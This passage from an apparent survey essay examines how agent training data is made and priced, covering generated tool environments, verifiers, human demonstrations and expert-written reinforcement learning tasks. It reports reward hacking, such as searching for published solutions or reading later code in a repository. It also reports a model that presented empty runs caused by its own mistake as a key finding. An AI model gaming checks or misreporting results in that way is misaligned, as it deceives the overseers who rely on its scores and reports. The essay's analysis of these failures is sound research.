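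Wang and colleagues didn't rely on the checking code alone, since a fault in the environment can make a good attempt look bad. GPT-5 reads the attempt together with the code's findings and makes the final decision. In reinforcement learning, a completed task scores 1, a partly completed one 0.1 and a failure 0, while a badly formatted call ends the attempt and scores −1. A student model with 8 billion parameters scored 65.9 on BFCL when trained with this combined verifier, compared with 60.0 with the code alone and 55.5 with a model given only the trajectory.

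The same team compared working software with simulated replies by training other copies of the students on the same tasks and tools, with GPT-5 writing the replies. The students trained on real code had higher overall scores at all three sizes and on all three tests, but the margins varied widely. At 8 billion parameters, they scored 65.9 against 52.5 on BFCL but only 33.5 against 31.3 on τ²-bench. The experiment used reinforcement learning, where the student learns from every attempt, including those with contradictory replies. SimSAT uses fine-tuning and can discard bad trajectories before training, so simulated replies may do less harm there.

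When two models reviewed GPT-5's code for 100 of the environments, one found bugs in 74% of them and the other in 83%. The researchers inspected the code by hand and traced 44% of the bugs to unusual inputs that the code didn't handle and 14% to operations that broke the database's constraints. By the two models' estimates, the bugs blocked only 14.0% and 11.5% of the tasks.

In *EnvScaler*, Song, Chang and colleagues (2026) put more effort into testing. They took tasks from existing datasets, including API-Bank, and had a model infer what kind of system each task belonged to and then program that system. One model made 100 test calls to each environment, some of them deliberately wrong, such as deleting a file that doesn't exist. Another read the code and the change in the data to check whether the tool had worked correctly. The researchers discarded environments that passed fewer than 85%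 of these tests and kept 191.

EnvScaler's verifiers also give partial credit. A model breaks each task into conditions and writes a function to check each one. The score is the share of conditions that hold at the end. For Dana's return there might be four: a return exists, it includes the blue kettle, it includes no other item, and the refund goes to card 4417. An agent that sends back both kettles would get 0.75. Partial credit lets a struggling student model learn from attempts that only partly succeed, but it also rewards returning a kettle Dana didn't ask to return.

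Wang and colleagues rated EnvScaler's environments as worse than those of their own Agent World Model, with about half of EnvScaler's tasks blocked. Student scores in a comparison by Huang and colleagues suggest otherwise. The 8-billion-parameter student trained with EnvScaler averaged 33.0 over three tests, while the one trained with Agent World Model averaged 28.0, barely above its starting score of 27.8. The training methods also differed. EnvScaler's student first learned from about 9,000 trajectories by a larger teacher, whereas Agent World Model's student went straight to reinforcement learning.

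Both systems are simpler than the services they imitate. GPT-5 wrote a tool only if one of the ten tasks required it, so an agent in Agent World Model rarely has to sort through dozens of irrelevant functions. Users are always already logged in. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their environments don't reproduce slow responses, unstable networks or the ways real systems typically fail, and that a model's version of business rules may differ from the real ones.

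### Fixing the plan before the conversation

Customers seldom supply everything in their first message, so demonstrations often need several turns, which are harder to generate than single requests. Each turn depends on the ones before it, so one invented order number can ruin the rest of the conversation. If a model gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 60% of the conversations will be free of mistakes.

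Prabhakar, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *APIGen-MT*, therefore decide what should happen in a conversation before generating it. Their pipeline has two phases, and they applied it to τ-bench's airline and retail environments. In the first phase, a model receives a selection of APIs, company rules, records and a description of a customer, and writes a plan containing the customer's instruction, the correct actions and the information the customer should receive at the end. To find actions that fit together, the researchers built a graph of the APIs, with an arrow from A to B wherever B can use A's output, and followed random paths through it.

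Programs check the plan's format, run its actions in the environment and test whether they break any company rule. A committee of models then votes on whether the plan makes sense and does what the customer wants. If a plan fails, a model summarises the reasons and the generator tries again.

In the second phase, one model plays the customer, who knows the instruction but nothing about the APIs, and another plays the agent in a conversation. A plan for Dana would specify the return of item K-20 from order 5571, with the refund going to card 4417. The simulated Dana might open with "my kettle leaks" and give her email address only when the agent asks for it. The agent can look things up in any order, but Prabhakar and colleagues keep the conversation only if, at the end, the database and the information given to the customer match the plan.

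This is much stricter than asking a model whether a conversation looks good, because the standard is set before the attempt. It also requires an environment that already works. The team published 5,000 of these trajectories and trained a family of models with 1 to 70 billion parameters on the pipeline's output.

### Trajectories from ordinary text

Generating tasks from a list of tools limits the tasks to what those tools can do. In *Unlocking Implicit Experience*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) start instead from web pages where people explain how to do things, such as claiming hospital costs back from an insurer. They sampled about 250,000 passages from a large collection of web text and found that around 14% described a multi-step procedure.

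The GEM pipeline first discards the other 86%. A model then lists the steps in each remaining passage, along with any conditions on them, and designs tools that could carry out those steps. GLM-4.6 writes a complete trajectory in one pass, including the system's rules, the user's messages, the agent's calls and the tools' replies. It then rewrites the trajectory with more tools, vaguer requests and longer chains of calls. Programs check that each call fits the tool's definition, and another model removes trajectories in which the agent uses a value that appears nowhere in the conversation.

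One trajectory came from a text about photo editing that limits font size to between 8 and 96 points. GLM-4.6 wrote an exchange in which the user asks for a size above 96, and the agent refuses and suggests one within the limit. Later a printer fails and the agent tries another. Trajectories average 16.3 tool calls, compared with 4.3 in APIGen-MT's data. The difficulty added by rewriting seems to matter, since leaving out that step lowered a 32-billion-parameter student's score on BFCL's multi-turn tasks from 44.9% to 32.5%.

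Xu and colleagues emphasise a comparison on τ²-bench. They trained student models on 10,000 GEM trajectories, which are unrelated to the benchmark's shop or airline, and compared them with student models trained on APIGen-MT or Simia-Tau, datasets that other teams generated in τ-bench's own environments. The figures are average success rates over four runs, in per cent.

| Training data | Retail, 8B student | Airline, 8B student | Retail, 32B student | Airline, 32B student |
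|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.2 | 13.0 | 43.2 | 21.0 |
| APIGen-MT (in-domain) | 42.5 | 23.5 | 44.5 | 36.0 |
| Simia-Tau (in-domain) | 43.2 | 35.5 | 48.0 | 38.0 |
| GEM (out-of-domain) | 44.5 | 22.0 | 55.5 | 35.5 |

GEM matches or beats the in-domain data on retail tasks, clearly so with the larger student. On airline tasks it comes last of the three at both sizes, narrowly with the 32B student but far behind Simia-Tau with the 8B one. The team calls the performance "comparable", which is fair overall but generous for the airline tasks. That is still a striking result for data made without any working tools. But the in-domain sets are generated too, so the comparison doesn't show how GEM would do against human demonstrations.

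GEM is further removed from real tools than the other methods. Its tools have never existed, and one model writes the call and the reply together, so nothing outside the text can show that the call was wrong. In exchange, GEM draws on human experience that no API specification contains, though only the part that people have written down.

### What is known about AI developers' own training

Several of these pipelines come from companies. Besides Apple's SimSAT, Salesforce produced APIGen and APIGen-MT, Snowflake researchers worked on Agent World Model, and the Chinese delivery company Meituan worked on GEM. These are mostly research projects that train small student models, and less is public about the data used to train large models.

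DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, built thousands of executable environments for its V3.2 model, according to Wang and colleagues, compared with 1,000 in Agent World Model. DeepSeek has released neither the environments nor the pipeline, so outsiders can't check the environments for bugs or see how much of the work people did. Alibaba's Tongyi lab has described a similar pipeline for fine-tuning and also kept it private.

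Nvidia has been more open with its Nemotron models. In the TOUCAN paper, Xu and colleagues count 310,051 tool-use trajectories in a 2025 release of Nemotron training data, about two-thirds of them multi-turn conversations. For the newer Nemotron 3 Super, Nvidia used simulated replies on a large scale. Lee and colleagues report that its general pipeline takes APIs from existing datasets and a hand-written set, and that its trajectories average only five steps. Nvidia generated APIs from scratch only for customer service. People therefore contribute at the start, by deciding which tools exist, and the number of hand-written APIs limits the data's coverage.

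Xu and colleagues note that the Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 reports both stress the value of many trajectories across many domains. Moonshot AI, which makes Kimi K2, also supplied human recordings of desktop tasks for OpenCUA's models, so at least one developer interested in large-scale trajectories has evidently not abandoned human demonstrations.

These models then produce the next round of data. Kimi K2 was one of TOUCAN's teachers, GLM-5.1 made SimSAT's trajectories and GLM-4.6 wrote GEM's. A student model learns to handle a return from its teacher's examples, and some of the teacher's ability may come from people its developer paid to demonstrate or judge such work. Counting only the "100 names" or "12 domains" at the start of a pipeline therefore understates the human work behind a generated example.

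## The view that experts should write tasks and checks and leave the demonstrations to models

People who would divide the work this way agree that the clerk knows things a model would not invent, but they would rather have her write those things into a check than record her at work. If the warehouse wants a serial number for every leaking kettle, she can add a check that Dana's return includes one. That check can then grade thousands of attempts, including some that take a route she has never used. It also stays useful when a stronger model can do the job better than the old demonstrations.

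Writing a check avoids the guesswork in AgentNet, where Claude had to make up reasons for what the annotators did. The clerk states what she wants, but she can state a requirement only if she is aware of it. She may always remember to ask for a serial number at work and still leave it off her list, and an agent trained against that list won't be rewarded for asking for one.

Much of the public case for this view comes from companies that sell expert-made tasks, so their arithmetic deserves a careful look.

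### When a cheap task wastes computing

Erdil, Barnett and Besiroglu (2025), in *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, set out the economic argument for Mechanize, a start-up that builds reinforcement learning tasks for AI companies. A developer with a fixed budget can buy a few carefully made tasks or many cheap ones, and they argue that the right choice depends on the computing time used in training. Reinforcement learning involves many attempts at each task, which use computing time even if the task teaches nothing.

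Their estimate starts from the length of an attempt in tokens, the fragments of words that a model reads and writes. Attempts at advanced tasks averaged about 100,000 tokens in August 2025. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, had observed lengths growing about fivefold a year, so Erdil and colleagues expected 500,000 tokens soon. They priced these at $15 per million, the rate that customers paid for the output of xAI's Grok 4, because a developer that trains on its chips gives up the chance to sell that output. With 64 attempts per task, as in the training of DeepSeek-R1, each use of a task costs

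500,000 × ($15 / 1,000,000) × 64 = $480

Developers use the same task in experiments and in the final training, and five uses bring the total to $2,400. With attempts of 100,000 tokens, five uses cost $480. That is close to $500 per task, the minimum they considered efficient at the time.

Data and computing are complements, they argue, so skimping on one wastes the money spent on the other. A simple formula shows when this holds. If a task costs c to buy and C to practise on, and a share q of such tasks teach the model something, each useful task costs

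(c + C) / q

Suppose that half of all $100 tasks are useful, and four-fifths of all $1,000 tasks. If computing costs $2,400 per task, a useful task costs $5,000 from the cheap batch and $4,250 from the expensive one. If computing costs $200 per task, the figures are $600 and $1,500. The argument therefore depends on how large the computing cost C is and how much the useful share q rises with the price of a task.

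The figure for C could be too high or too low. It could be too high because a customer's price includes the seller's profit, and that price equals the developer's loss only if customers would have bought the extra capacity. Part of an agent's transcript is also tool replies, which the model only reads, and reading is cheaper than writing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) lists $8 per million tokens read and $40 per million written. The figure could be too low because it leaves out the computing needed to adjust the model after the attempts, and the same calculation at $40 per million would give $6,400.

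For smaller training runs, C is far lower. Mercor's *Training frontier knowledge work agents* (2026) describes training with 16 attempts per task and at most 128,000 tokens per attempt. At Mechanize's price of $15 per million tokens, one use of the longest task would cost about $31 instead of $480, and the open models that Mercor trained are probably cheaper to run than Grok 4. The argument is strongest for the few companies that train flagship models, and Mechanize addressed it to them.

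Erdil and colleagues give no measurements of q. A carefully made task plausibly teaches more than a hasty one, but a developer can raise q without paying people more. It can try each task a few times and drop the ones that look broken, long before spending $2,400 on them. It can also have models test and repair the tasks.

The essay forecast that within about a year developers would pay a few thousand dollars per task. Instead of using generated tasks or those that low-paid contractors produce in bulk, they would increasingly rely on full-time experts who spend months crafting individual tasks. In early 2026, about halfway through that year, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people for Epoch AI, nine in calls and nine in writing. The interviewees worked at start-ups that build environments, at leading AI developers and at newer ones. Most of the task prices they mentioned were between $200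 and $2,000, so prices were approaching the forecast but had not reached it. It is unclear whether they reached it by August, because developers don't publish what they pay.

There is less evidence of a move away from generated tasks. Nvidia's simulated tool replies and DeepSeek's thousands of environments both came after the forecast. Expert-made tasks are now available in bulk too. Mercor licenses more than 50,000 ready-made tasks in over 30 fields, according to its paper *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*.

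### Gamed checks and hurried experts

According to Barber and Denain, developers use expert-made tasks for reinforcement learning, for testing models, and as a source of trajectories for fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning is the main use, and an employee of one start-up put demand for it at 10 to 20 times the demand for tests. Fine-tuning is practical when good attempts are easy to get but a reliable grader isn't. One founder said that developers that trail the leaders favour it because large-scale reinforcement learning is hard to run. Sellers often don't know which use a customer has in mind, but it hardly matters to them because the same task and check can serve all three.

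Many of the environments are copies of commercial software such as Airbnb or Excel. One replica can support hundreds of tasks, like finding the cheapest two-bedroom flat for certain dates or building a pivot table from raw sales figures. Companies don't always welcome agents on the originals. Amazon has blocked most agents from its site and sued Perplexity, an AI search company, over a shopping agent. But a researcher at an AI developer complained that "what everyone does is vibe code a buggy website", meaning that a model writes the replica and nobody checks it properly. Any task an expert writes for such a replica is then affected by its bugs.

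Interviewees most consistently worried about reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task. In a coding task, for example, the model may search for the published solution or read later versions of the code left in the repository. One founder said it takes "many many iterations" to make a check robust against this. A faulty check rewards the same mistake every time the model makes it, while a faulty recorded demonstration is only one bad example among thousands.

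Quality control also kept suppliers from growing. "Finding the experts isn't that hard", one founder said, but managing them and checking their work is. A researcher at a newer developer wondered how to ensure that contractors were not using language models to write the tasks. If they are, the developer pays expert prices for synthetic data and probably doesn't know it.

These are anonymous opinions from a small group, and founders who sell high-quality tasks have a reason to say that such tasks are scarce. Still, the researchers who buy the tasks raised the same problems. If they are right, hiring more experts does not produce proportionally more good checks, because somebody has to review the reviewers' work.

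### The tasks that a model almost never solves

Experts can write tasks that are too hard for any available model, and then there are no demonstrations to keep. Several people told Barber and Denain that they wanted the model to succeed on at least 2–3% of attempts, or at least once in 64 or 128. If it succeeds on a given task with probability p, and the developer runs k separate attempts, the chance of at least one success is

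1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

The term (1 − p)ᵏ is the chance that every attempt fails. The table applies this to three groups of 100 tasks, with 64 attempts per task. The last column assumes a check that wrongly passes 1% of failed attempts.

| Success rate per attempt | Chance of at least one success | Expected successes from 100 tasks | Share of passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | almost 100% | 1,920 | 2% |
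| 2% | 73% | 128 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 6% | 6 | 91% |

Keeping the successful attempts therefore fills the training set with easy tasks. If the developer keeps them all, the easiest group supplies more than 93% of the examples and the hardest about 0.3%. Keeping one success per task helps, but the hardest group still supplies about 6 of 179 examples. For a task with a 0.1% success rate to have the same 73% chance of at least one success as a task with a 2% rate, the developer would need about 1,300 attempts at it.

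More attempts don't improve the last column. A check that is wrong 1% of the time is good enough for easy tasks, but on the hardest ones nearly all the "successes" would be failures that the check passed. This supports spending expert time on checks. The checks must also be most accurate on the tasks where the developer has the fewest real successes to test them on.

A success rate averaged over many tasks can be misleading because it doesn't show how the successes are distributed. If a model that averages 2% has a 2% chance of solving each task on each attempt, 64 attempts per task would produce at least one demonstration for 73% of the tasks. If it instead solves 2% of the tasks every time and never solves the rest, the extra attempts would not produce demonstrations for any more tasks.

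A task that nobody has solved may be impossible. One founder wanted a second annotator to solve such tasks without seeing the answer. This brings back human demonstrations as proof that the tasks can be done, and the recordings could also be used for training. PC Agent-E, a computer-use agent, goes further and starts from a small set of human demonstrations, which a model then extends. Another option is to keep unsolved tasks in the training mix until the model improves. One interviewee described mixing tasks with success rates of 0%, 5% and 30%, because training on the easier ones can bring the hardest within reach, and dropping a task once the model solves it about 70% of the time.

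### How well the teachers do professional work

The number of tasks without a usable demonstration depends on the best available teacher, and teachers have improved quickly. The Remote Labor Index tests agents on real freelance work. According to Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index*, its 240 projects cover 23 fields, including architecture and video animation, and represent more than 6,000 hours of professional work. That is about 25 hours per project. An agent's score is the share of projects in which its result is as good as a client would expect from a professional.

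The best agent scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, although better software around the models contributed to the rise. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2, about twice the score of Claude Opus 5.5 or OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A teacher model at that level could demonstrate roughly four projects in ten on the first try, and presumably more with repeated attempts. The score doesn't show whether the model comes close on the other six or has no chance.

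Epoch AI looked more closely at a smaller set of 11 tasks from its own office, in five areas ranging from graphic design to planning research (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Six models each attempted every task once, with about the same background information as a new employee and no human help. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) report in *We tried to automate Epoch* that the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria on average. They count this as failure because an editor would have rejected or revised every result.

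One of the failures would have made a particularly bad training example. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. A student model trained on this trajectory would learn to make the same mistake and write it up confidently and well. A check would catch the mistake only if the check's author had thought to ask why runs were empty.

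The models did better on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis. Hong and colleagues dropped one chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually gets it right in one try, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

The newest models had still not matched employees by November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models reached the employee standard on any task. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This bias is a problem when a model grades its own demonstrations, and it is probably the best evidence so far for letting experts set the standard.

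The results point to a difficulty for this view, though they cover only eleven tasks from one employer and Epoch set the standard itself. Models fall short mainly on open-ended work that takes judgement, which Hong had to grade by hand. Experts can most easily write a program or a list of criteria to check clearly defined work, which models already do fairly well.

### Training on 874 expert tasks

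Mercor's benchmark, APEX-Agents, is the most direct published test of what models can learn from expert-written tasks. It has 480 tasks from investment banking, management consulting and corporate law. They take place in 33 simulated offices, or "worlds", with more than 160 files each on average, according to Epoch AI's *APEX-Agents*. The agent works with documents, spreadsheets, email and chat. For each task, an expert wrote one to ten pass-or-fail criteria, and a model judges the agent's work against them. An attempt succeeds only if it meets every criterion.

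Foody, Vidgen and Robinson (January 2026) reported in *Expert data drives model performance* on training with 874 other tasks from 50 separate worlds. Applied Compute, Mercor's partner, trained GLM 4.6, an open model with 355 billion parameters, for one pass through the tasks using reinforcement learning. It did no fine-tuning beforehand and used every task unchanged. It held out two worlds per profession to test whether the model was merely memorising.

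GLM 4.6 started with a first-try success rate of 3.8%, just above the minimum interviewees wanted, and met 12.1% of the criteria on average. Foody and colleagues report that training nearly doubled both figures and tripled the success rate in law. That is a large effect for 874 tasks, but the trained model's overall success rate was still below 7.6%, so it failed more than nine tasks in ten on the first try.

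They give one example of what changed. A task asked whether a company's payments to shareholders complied with US tax law. Before training, GLM 4.6 read the payment records, assumed that they matched each person's share of the company and wrote a professional-looking memo in favour of the company. The trained version read the relevant sections of the tax code, ran small programs to check the sums and found that one shareholder had received too much in two of the years. No expert had demonstrated this. The model found it by trial and error, with the experts' criteria to tell it which attempts were better. (Mercor chose the example, so it may be more flattering than most.)

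Two further rounds used about twice as many tasks:

- In February, Foody, Vidgen and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Data leads to SOTA Legal Performance on APEX-Agents*, reported on GLM 4.7 trained with almost 2,000 tasks. It went to the top of the benchmark's ranking in corporate law.
- In September, Mercor reported on Qwen3.5-397B, an open model from Alibaba, trained with 1,928 tasks. Its first-try success rate rose from 16.11% to 27.29%.

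A model could improve on APEX-Agents by learning patterns specific to that test, so Robinson (2026), in *Generalization results from training on the APEX-Agents dev set*, evaluated the trained GLM 4.7 on other tests. On Toolathlon, which has 604 tools in 32 applications, its score rose from 26.5% to 34.6%. On GDPval, a test of professional work in 44 occupations, judges rated 62.7% of its results as good as or better than the comparison work, up from 55.0% before training, in a single run. It also improved at medical questions, though the training tasks came only from law, consulting and finance. Robinson attributes this to better working habits, such as keeping details and checking intermediate results.

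The September report shows that scores can easily change for reasons other than the tasks. Before training, the engineers read failed attempts and found faults in the harness, the software that connects the model to its tools. A PowerPoint tool returned an empty reply even when it had worked, and a PDF reader scrambled tables with several columns. Fixing these and similar faults raised the average score of a smaller model, Qwen3.6-35B, from 22.74% to 28.69% without any training. Mercor estimates that one full pass through the training tasks with the unrepaired software would have raised the score by about as much.

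Even criteria written by experts needed correction. In September Mercor (2026) revised APEX-Agents so that it "no longer rewards noncommittal answers". All the training results above came before the revision, and the training tasks in the September run had the same form as those in the test. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from learning to give noncommittal answers.

Mercor sells these tasks. Its annual recurring revenue was $450 million in October 2025, when it raised new investment, according to Contrary Research. Its reports don't include the comparison a buyer would most want, which is to train the same model in the same way on an equal number of generated tasks. Independent studies of expert-built environments appear to be lacking, partly because Mercor forbids anyone to train on the 480 test tasks it publishes, and sells the training tasks rather than releasing them.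 It has released the code, the trained models and records of the test attempts from the September run, so outsiders can check the scores, but they can't repeat the training without the data.

### The same test with generated tasks

Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *WorkGenesis*, came close to running the missing comparison. In their pipeline, a model, GLM-5.2, also does the expert's part. It starts with one of 65 occupations and searches the public web for real files from that line of work, such as a technical drawing or a budget. It then writes the missing documents to go with them, a request like one a manager might send, and about 42 weighted criteria for judging the result.

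Such tasks are often inconsistent. The request may mention a table that is in none of the files, or a criterion may require something that the request didn't include. To find these faults, Zhu and colleagues have a separate agent attempt the task and a model score the result. For every criterion that the agent misses, the model attributes the failure to the agent, the task or the criterion. If it attributes the failure to the task or the criterion, the pipeline rewrites that part without changing the real files and tries again. It discards the task after three unsuccessful rounds.

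At first, the average task had 1.66 faulty criteria and 0.92 criteria that failed because of a fault in the task. After three rounds, both figures were zero. These zeros are weaker evidence of quality than they seem, because the pipeline accepts a task only when the count reaches zero. GLM-5.2 also drives every stage, so they show only that GLM-5.2 can no longer detect faults in its own work, and an expert might still find several.

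The training results are harder to dismiss. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3.6-35B on 20,000 of GLM-5.2's trajectories, one per task. Qwen's first-try success rate on APEX-Agents rose 11.8 points, from 13.4% to 25.2%, and its score on JobBench, a test of work that professionals would like to delegate, rose from 15.0% to 25.2%. Mercor had trained the same Qwen model on its 1,928 expert tasks and reported a similar gain on APEX-Agents, of 10 to 12 points.

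The two sets of scores are not comparable, because the teams used different harnesses and judges, and Zhu's team left out 28 of the 480 tasks. Even the gains are only roughly comparable, because Mercor's student learned from its own attempts, while the WorkGenesis student copied a much larger teacher, GLM-5.2, which accounts for some of its improvement. A reading generous to the experts is that one of their tasks improved a student as much as ten generated ones, but fine-tuning may also need more examples than reinforcement learning does. Either way, a gain of this size did not require expert-written training tasks, although measuring it depended on an expert-written test.

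Copying a teacher limits a student in a way that reinforcement learning does not. GLM-5.2, the teacher, scored 29.7% in the same comparison, so the student had already closed most of the gap. To improve much further, it would need a better teacher or practice through reinforcement learning. Better teachers exist, at least for this kind of work. By late 2026, Mercor listed Google's Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4% on APEX-Agents, so it could demonstrate most of the tasks at the first attempt.

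### Limits on learning from another company's model

Many developers are not allowed to use such a model as a teacher. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have all forbidden customers, in their terms of service, to use their services or the output to develop competing models. The wording differs between companies and changes over time, and it isn't always clear whether a small research model competes with anything. But a company that plans to sell its own agent would take a legal risk by training on several thousand trajectories from Gemini. The restriction doesn't stop Google from training its next model on Gemini's attempts.

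The usual way around this is to use open models with permissive licences, which may be one reason so many pipelines, from TOUCAN to WorkGenesis, use them as teachers. An open teacher need not be much weaker on APEX-Agents, where Zhu and colleagues measured 29.7% for GLM-5.2 and 29.9% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The gap would be larger on Epoch's office tasks, where Mantell and Stewart found that open models struggled even with the clearly defined ones. They also put the best open model six to seven months behind the leading closed models in cybersecurity.

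Reinforcement learning on expert-written tasks largely avoids the problem, because the student learns from its own attempts and needs no teacher. This helps companies that can't use the best models as teachers. Some of the problem may remain, because the training often relies on another model to judge the attempts. If the judge is a commercial model, its scores also shape the student, and whether the provider's terms allow that depends on their wording.

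## What a usable trajectory costs

Published prices for training examples are hard to compare because some include failed attempts and others leave them out. If a pipeline spends 50 cents on each attempt and keeps half of them, every trajectory it keeps has cost a dollar, plus a share of what it cost to build the pipeline. The same formula works for people and models:

cost per usable trajectory = (production + checking) / share accepted + fixed costs / number accepted

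Production and checking are costs per attempt.

| Part | People demonstrate | Models generate |
|---|---|---|
| Production | Wages for doing and recording the task, plus any reasoning a model adds | Model calls that write the task, attempt it and simulate replies |
| Checking | Reviewers' wages | Model calls or programs that judge the attempt |
| Share accepted | Recordings that pass review | Attempts that pass the checks |
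| Fixed costs | Recording software, recruitment and training | The pipeline and any working environments |

Suppose a shop pays clerks $2 to record a return like Dana's and reviewers $1 to check each recording. It keeps 75% of the recordings and spends $1,000 on software for a set of 1,000 usable trajectories. Each usable trajectory then costs $3 / 0.75 + $1,000 / 1,000, or $5.

### API-Bank's 98% saving

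In 2023, Li and colleagues paid $8 per dialogue for API-Bank's hand-made test set and $0.10 per dialogue for its generated training set, and reported a saving of 98%. The hand-made dialogues average 2.4 API calls, but each took four people: two to discuss how to annotate it and two to check the result.

Of the 400 dialogues, 21.5% were discarded. If all 400 cost $8 each, a usable one cost about $10.20. A model acting as tester discarded 35% of the generated ones, which by the same calculation raises their cost to about 15 cents per usable one, still a saving of 98%.

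Fixed costs matter much more. Senior engineers spent 98 person-days building the 73 working APIs for the test set. At an assumed $25 an hour, that is $19,600, or another $62 for each of the 314 dialogues. The generated dialogues needed no working APIs because ChatGPT invented both the APIs and their replies. Human annotators could have invented them too, so much of the difference in total cost comes from not building working software.

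The 10-cent price also depended on dividing up the work. When Li and colleagues put all the requirements in one prompt, only 5% of ChatGPT's output and 25% of GPT-4's was usable. They then split the job into five steps, ending with the tester, and annotators judged 94% of a sample of the dialogues that passed it usable. At 10 cents per dialogue and a 5% acceptance rate, each usable dialogue would have cost $2.

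### Newer prices

Most newer figures are for browser and desktop agents. In *AgentSynth*, Xie, Xu and colleagues (2025) had models propose and carry out a chain of short tasks on an Ubuntu desktop, then merged them into one long task. They put the cost at $0.60 per trajectory and cite prices for three sets of web trajectories, AgentTrek, Explorer and InSTA. *Fara-7B* (2025) describes 145,000 trajectories from live websites and estimates their cost from the token counts of a sample of 600.

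*SAP* (2026) reports the measured cost of 500 validated conversations for agents that call APIs. *LOGIGEN* (2026) gives its costs in yuan, converted here at seven yuan to the dollar.

| Dataset | Year | Reported price | What the price covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| API-Bank, by hand | 2023 | $8 | Annotating a short dialogue, without building the APIs |
| API-Bank, generated | 2023 | $0.10 | Model calls for a similar dialogue |
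| AgentNet, human | 2025 | about $1.45 | Recording about 19 actions, plus model-written reasoning |
| AgentSynth | 2025 | $0.60 | Model calls for about 50 desktop actions |
| AgentTrek | 2025 | $0.55 | One web trajectory |
| Explorer | 2025 | $0.28 | One web trajectory |
| InSTA | 2025 | $0.27 | One web trajectory |
| Fara-7B | 2025 | about $1 | Attempting and checking about 19 steps on live websites |
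| LOGIGEN | 2026 | about $0.20 | One trajectory, without building its environment |
| SAP | 2026 | $0.49 | Model calls for a validated conversation with several turns |
| SimSAT | 2026 | $0.54 | Simulating and judging one trajectory, without writing the task |

Recording ordinary human clicks costs about as much as generating them. Wang and colleagues spent about $20,000 on annotating AgentNet's 22,000 tasks, or 91 cents per task. Fara-7B's trajectories are about the same length and cost around $1 each. The reasoning that Claude added to AgentNet costs roughly another 60 cents per task, which brings the human dataset to about $1.50 per task, or 1.5 times the cost of Fara-7B's.

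API-Bank's annotators cost much more because their work was slower. They had to think of a request, write the exact calls, run them and write the answer, whereas AgentNet's annotators just used their computers and completed about ten tasks an hour. Human examples for API agents will therefore probably cost closer to $8 than to 91 cents, which makes generated ones, at about 50 cents, much cheaper.

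The cheap web trajectories also leave out many tasks. According to *Fara-1.5* (2026), which describes the successor to Fara-7B's pipeline, training on the open web never includes a successful login, a confirmed purchase or a sent message. AgentSynth also avoids tasks that need a login. Neither pipeline could have produced Dana's return without a copy of the shop to practise on, and building that copy would add a fixed cost.

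### Wages of $2 to $25 an hour

Xie and colleagues describe AgentSynth as "orders of magnitude cheaper than human annotations". They base this on the hours people spent on three tests, priced at $2 an hour for low-income countries and $25 for graduate students. (TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company.)

| Test | Hours per task | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $25 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
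| τ-bench | 2 | $4 | $50 |
| OSWorld | 4.4 | $8.80 | $110 |
| TheAgentCompany | 17 | $34 | $425 |

The human price varies more than twelvefold across the wage range, but what the hours cover is a bigger problem for the comparison. Nine computer science students spent about 1,800 hours on OSWorld's 412 tasks, none of which should take more than 15 steps. Most of that time must have gone into designing the tasks and their checks. The two hours for τ-bench are an estimate by Xie and colleagues, which assumes that someone spent three minutes inspecting each of 40 trials per task. The table therefore compares the price of a carefully built test task with the price of a single generated trajectory.

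AgentNet is a fairer comparison. At ten recordings an hour, the same wages give $0.20 to $2.50 per recording, a range that includes AgentSynth's $0.60. AgentNet's figures imply a wage of about $9 an hour. But AgentSynth's trajectories are nearly three times as long, so they cost about 1.2 cents per action, compared with 4.9 cents for AgentNet. To match AgentSynth's cost per action, human annotators would have to earn only a little over $2 an hour.

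### Counting the failures

SimSAT's $0.54 consists of 30 cents for the attempt with its simulated replies and 24 cents for three verdicts from the judge. It leaves out writing the tasks, at 4 cents each, and every attempt that failed. Lee and colleagues published the number of items at each stage, so the full cost can be estimated:

| Stage | Number | Price each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications designed | 65 | $0.09 | $6 |
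| Tasks written | 82,352 | $0.04 | $3,294 |
| Tasks attempted | 25,729 | $0.30 | $7,719 |
| Completed trajectories judged | 18,682 | $0.24 | $4,484 |

The total is about $15,500 for 13,506 usable trajectories, or $1.15 each, roughly twice the quoted price. This is an estimate, since attempts that broke off early probably cost less than 30 cents, and it excludes the researchers' own time. Removing the 8% of accepted trajectories that human reviewers disputed would raise the price to $1.25 each.

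AgentSynth's price needs the same correction. It covers a typical run of 50 steps at about 1.1 cents each, but the pipeline produces a complete trajectory for only 52% of its longest tasks. If the failed runs cost as much as the successful ones, a usable trajectory also costs about $1.15.

AgentSynth and SAP both keep the usable parts of a failed attempt. When an AgentSynth run only partly succeeds, another model rewrites the task to match what the agent did. If Dana's agent had found her order but never opened a return, the run could still serve as a good example of looking up an order. SAP retries only the call that failed and keeps the rest of the conversation.

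### The price of checking

Checking answers can cost far more than generating them. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) reports the costs of generating preference pairs, which are two answers to the same prompt with a label for the better one. One set of 105,128 pairs cost $1,068, and writing the answers accounted for $16 of that. Nearly all the rest apparently paid for a larger model to vote on which answer was better. The answers were short and came from a very cheap generator, so the proportions will be different for agents.

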